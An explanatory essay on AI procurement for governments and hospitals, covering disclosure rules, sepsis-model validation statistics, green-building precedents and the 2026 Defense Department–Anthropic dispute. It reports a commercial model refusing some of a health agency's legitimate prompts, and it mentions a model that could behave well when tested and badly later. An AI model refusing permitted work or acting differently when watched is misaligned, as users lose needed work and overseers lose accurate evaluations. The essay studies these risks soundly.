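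The model clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer that copies them still lacks an acceptance test. The buyer must also fill in annexes describing the system's intended purpose and the data involved. This is useful because it makes the buyer state its objective before the vendor's default takes effect. But a buyer without the necessary expertise may ask the vendor to fill in the annexes.

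US rules on health software come closest to addressing the problem with Epic's first sepsis model. ONC, the health department's technology office, completed a rule in late 2023 that requires makers of certified record software to show users how the predictive tools they supply were built and tested. This includes what a tool predicts, which data trained it and how it performed in any external validation. A hospital could have learned from such a disclosure that a sepsis model's label came from billing records. A clinician who knows how hospitals bill for sepsis could see the problem without training in statistics.

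This rule applies to software makers that seek certification, not to hospitals. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare pays hospitals less if they don't use certified record systems, so large vendors have little choice. The rule requires disclosure only for tools that the record vendor supplies itself, so an independent company selling a sepsis model directly to a hospital doesn't have to provide the same information. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so a hospital would need to check that they still apply before relying on them. Either way, a hospital can protect itself by requiring the same information in its contract.

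## Whether purchasing requirements change what vendors deliver

A contract term protects a hospital or a city only if the vendor supplies a better system because of it. The argument that vendors will do this rests on three claims. Large buyers provide enough of a vendor's income that it has to take their terms seriously. Vendors would rather change a product than lose the contract. And because software is cheap to copy, a change made for one demanding buyer reaches the others. If all three are true, a few well-staffed buyers can improve AI for thousands of organizations that could never test it, and they can do so without new legislation, an advantage that the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) stresses for US states.

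### How well the three claims hold up

Buying power varies widely. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median value of a state AI contract at about $1 million, which is a lot of money to a small company selling permit software but very little to a company like Microsoft. Federal contracts can be much larger. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Yet Anthropic later refused the department's terms, knowing it could lose this work and much more.

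There is better evidence that vendors adapt. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the standard commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use the model for its mission. Anthropic had also developed Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. But staff notice a refusal immediately and can complain about it. The episode shows that a vendor will fix a fault its customer can see, which the theory of neglect also predicts. It provides little evidence about whether vendors fix faults that only a test would reveal.

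Claude Gov also counts against the third claim, because a vendor that builds a separate product for one customer doesn't have to change the product everyone else gets. Epic's second sepsis model reached other hospitals, but 125 organizations were still using the first version two and a half years later. Improvements spread most easily when the vendor puts them into its standard product and customers can adopt them without specialists.

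### Green buildings, accessibility and face recognition

The best-measured precedent comes from California, where some cities in the 2000s began requiring new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a points-based certificate from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) asked whether private developers also began to meet the standard, although the rules did not apply to them. They matched 26 cities that had adopted a rule with 180 cities without one that had similar populations and shares of Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences.

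Each year under a rule was associated with 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, about 30% above the average. In cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one, private registrations rose by about 12%. When Simcoe and Toffel compared each city's trend before and after the rule, the increase was still significant in the neighboring cities but not in the cities that had adopted rules. The sample included only 26 adopting cities, so the estimate for them was imprecise.

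Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock. Architects had little reason to learn the standard until developers wanted such buildings, and developers had little reason to want them until enough architects could design them. The rules guaranteed demand from city governments. About nine more professionals a year passed the LEED exam in cities with rules than in the matched cities, though this result was only weakly significant. If the rules had worked mainly by making developers aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in cities with more environmentally minded residents, but they did not.

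Simcoe and Toffel's study measures how far LEED certification spread, not how well the buildings performed. Registering a building only declares an intention to certify it, and LEED rewards design features more than measured energy use. They report mixed evidence on whether certified buildings cost less to run. An AI certificate could spread the same way without making any model more accurate.

They also warn against applying their results where the government buys a small share of the product, where buyers gain little directly from meeting the standard, or where the standard and the technology are already mature. Federal, state and local governments account for about 26% of American spending on building maintenance and repair. Their share of the market for general-purpose language models is probably much smaller. AI standards are certainly not mature, so there is room for a large buyer to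 promote one, but AI does not yet have an equivalent of LEED.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires US federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, but vendors typically describe their own compliance by filling in a standard template. The agency has to try the product, for example with a screen reader, to find out whether the answers are right. If it only files the template, it is relying on the vendor's unchecked claims, as a city does when it files a GovAI FactSheet.

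Face recognition has had independent tests for many years. Developers submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on photographs that the developers have not seen and publishes the results by name. In 2018 NIST reported that the best algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. Neural networks were improving image recognition everywhere during those years, so the tests can't explain all of this improvement. The tests let an airport see which products had improved without collecting millions of photographs itself, but they do not cover the airport's own cameras or what its staff do with a match.

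### What is known about AI purchasing rules

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how well AI systems perform with and without purchasing rules, and the GSA clause is too recent for one. The third claim will also make the clause's effect hard to measure. Researchers might compare a chatbot bought just before October 19, 2026, with the same chatbot bought under the clause just after. If the vendor improved the product for everyone, the two will perform equally well, and the clause will seem to have had no effect. Comparing the chatbot over time with similar products that are not sold to the government would be more informative.

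The evidence so far is mostly about whether governments set requirements at all. In state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, the Federation of American Scientists found that 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate, while only 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since an enforceable right to audit can matter more than many vague promises. Still, vendors can't be expected to adapt to requirements that most contracts leave out. Some of these contracts last a decade or more, so better templates will take years to replace the old terms.

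Purchasing rules also don't cover systems that a government acquires without buying them. In 2018 the public learned that the New Orleans police had been using Palantir's software to help decide where to send officers. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports that Palantir had donated the software, so the city's checks on purchases did not apply, and key officials and council members did not know about the arrangement. Stricter contract language would not have helped there, but a rule requiring review of every new system, whatever its price, would have.

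### Why a right to test is not a test

Even a well-written contract can leave a buyer unable to check the vendor's claims. Suppose a vendor says its sepsis tool catches 80% of cases, but it actually catches 60%. A hospital with 100 true sepsis cases can easily detect the difference. If it rejects the claim whenever the tool catches 72 or fewer of them, it will wrongly reject an accurate 80% claim only about 3% of the time and detect this exaggeration more than 99% of the time.

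Finding 100 cases is the hard part. In the Mass General Brigham study, Dutta and colleagues found sepsis in 2.9% of encounters, and at that rate it takes about 3,450 encounters to find 100 cases. Mass General Brigham's two academic hospitals each averaged 100 cases every ten days. Its two critical access hospitals together had 102 cases in five and a half months, because only 0.9% of their encounters involved sepsis.

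The wait also depends on how the hospital defines the disease. The table uses the case counts from the two small hospitals. The third column shows how often a test on that many cases would show that the 80% claim is false, if the hospital accepts at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

| Definition of sepsis | Cases at the two small hospitals in 5.5 months | Chance of exposing the false claim | Time to reach 100 cases |
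|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 102 | over 99% | 5 months |
| CDC surveillance definition | 31 | 75% | 18 months |
| Medicare quality measure | 19 | 51% | 29 months |

With the Medicare definition, five and a half months of testing would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the exaggeration. Smaller exaggerations take much longer to detect. If the tool actually caught 75% of cases, a hospital would need about 420 cases to have an 80% chance of disproving the claim that it catches 80%. Collecting that many would take these two hospitals nearly two years even with the Sepsis-3 definition, and the vendor might release a new version in the meantime.

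The hospital must also look for sepsis among the patients the tool did not flag, because reviewing only the alerts shows the positive predictive value but not how many cases the tool missed. More staff would speed up the review of records, but a small hospital would still have to wait for enough sepsis cases, even with an excellent data scientist.

### Pooled tests, certificates and in-house staff

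Small hospitals can shorten the wait by combining their cases. Ten hospitals the size of these two would together see 100 Sepsis-3 cases in about five weeks. They would need to agree on one definition, run the same version of the tool and record its scores the same way. A shared evaluator, such as a university or a state agency, could analyze the results.

The results from Mass General Brigham suggest how much a small hospital could learn from such a test. The model ranked patients about as well at the small hospitals as across the whole group, with an AUROC of 0.89 in both, so the group's figure would have been accurate for the small hospitals. But at the setting that caught 60% of cases, the positive predictive value across the group was 20%, meaning that 20% of alerts were correct. If the model wrongly flagged the same share of patients without sepsis at the small hospitals, only about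 7% of alerts there would be correct, because sepsis was much rarer. A small hospital that knew its own sepsis rate could make this correction itself, with far less work than a full validation.

Pooling can also hide a bad result. If a tool catches 80% of cases at nine hospitals of equal size and 40% at the tenth, the pooled figure is 76%, and the tenth hospital will think its tool is fine. A small local check would probably reveal a failure that large. With 19 cases, the test in the table would reject the 80% claim about 96% of the time if the tool caught only 40%. Pooled tests are therefore best for detecting moderate exaggeration, and local checks are best for detecting a serious failure at one site.

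Certification is the easiest option for the buyer, who only has to look for a certificate. But the certificate covers only the version that the certifier tested, and a hosted model may change the following month. A pass mark also gives vendors a reason to stop improving once they reach it. Simcoe and Toffel raise this possibility for green products, where suppliers may cluster just above a sharp cutoff, including some that would otherwise have done better. Publishing each product's score, as NIST does for face recognition, avoids this problem, but buyers then have to decide what score is good enough.

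Under any of these arrangements, the hospital's own staff still have to choose an outcome and a threshold, and notice when the alerts stop making sense. But validating every product from scratch takes many more cases and specialists, and a small hospital would do better to share that cost than to hire its own specialists.

### Objections to relying on purchasing rules

Compliance costs could favor large vendors. PSC, a trade association for government contractors, told GSA that the agency's June draft could burden small businesses disproportionately, and asked for a phased timetable (PSC, 2026). The concern is reasonable because much of the cost doesn't depend on contract size. Paperwork that costs $50,000 takes 5% of a $1 million contract but 0.05% of a $100 million one. If small vendors leave, buyers will have fewer alternatives and vendor lock-in may get worse.

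When the buyer or a shared evaluator does the testing, a small company with a good product doesn't have to pay for its own validation study, and it gains a credible result that helps it compete with a bigger rival's brand. The Federation of American Scientists recommends matching the review to the risk, which would spare makers of low-risk tools the heavier reviews. It also wants to make vendor fact sheets mandatory, but vendors could still return them without any performance results.

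Large companies also objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia argued that the June draft would shut open-weight models out of government contracts, because their publishers may never see government data and could not comply with the duties passed on to them. A coalition of contractors said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or make its developer reveal the intermediate steps behind an answer.

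These are good arguments against making vendors promise things they cannot control, but weaker ones against measuring performance, since Palantir can still test its own finished product. GSA narrowed several of the disputed duties in the final clause but kept the government's right to test.

Rules may also go unenforced. Several of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied went ahead with purchases even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. An agency that depends on a system will often find a reason to keep it. An acceptance test helps because officials can withhold payment without starting a dispute, but it works only if the agency has enough cases to run it.

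Even expert testers miss some behavior. In October 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Its reviewers had also seen examples, omitted from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. A city or hospital has less access and far less skill than METR.

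Purchasing rules are still useful despite this objection, though it limits what they can achieve. Ordinary tests on enough cases reveal bad labels, poor thresholds and exaggerated accuracy figures, but they may miss a model that behaves well when tested and badly later. To guard against that risk, a buyer can limit what the system can do without a person's approval and keep the ability to switch it off. Neither precaution depends on predicting the model's behavior.

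### The Defense Department and Anthropic

These arguments all assume that the buyer wants what the public wants. In 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic disputed how far a vendor may limit what its customer does with a model. The dispute tested the assumption with a buyer that had plenty of money and power.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

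In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another vendor. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include a term allowing any lawful use.

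On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. The department designated it a supply chain risk in early March, under two different laws.

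Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down one designation and the wider bans. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its vendor but not to impose these penalties. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought the department could reasonably worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

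On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing.

Neither side could use a test to settle whether the model was reliable. At a hearing in May, one appeals judge called the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model. If so, unpredictability is a reason for caution about every vendor, and switching vendors does not remove it.

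The department did replace Anthropic quickly, moving about 90% of its classified work to other vendors' models by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute. Grok and ChatGPT also joined Google's Gemini on the department's unclassified AI portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A buyer this large can therefore escape lock-in within months. Michael said that some military users preferred the new models, but the department had an interest in saying so and Vincent's report includes no test results.

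So the department could change its vendor much more easily than it could change Anthropic's terms. Whether the outcome serves the public depends on who should set such limits. The department argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses a tool, and that no company should have a veto. This is a strong argument about authority, because voters can't remove a vendor's executives. But the people a surveillance system watches are not party to the contract, and Anthropic's restrictions protected them where it believed the law had fallen behind. Legislation could protect them without depending on a vendor's policy, which the vendor can change or a competitor can decline to copy.

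Buyers may also try to change the model itself. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents Biddle obtained in which the department sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says that it rejected this language and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this hours later. Fewer refusals could mean fewer pointless interruptions for analysts or fewer checks on harmful requests, and a refusal rate alone does not show which. The wording became public only because The Intercept, Biddle's news organization, sued for the records.
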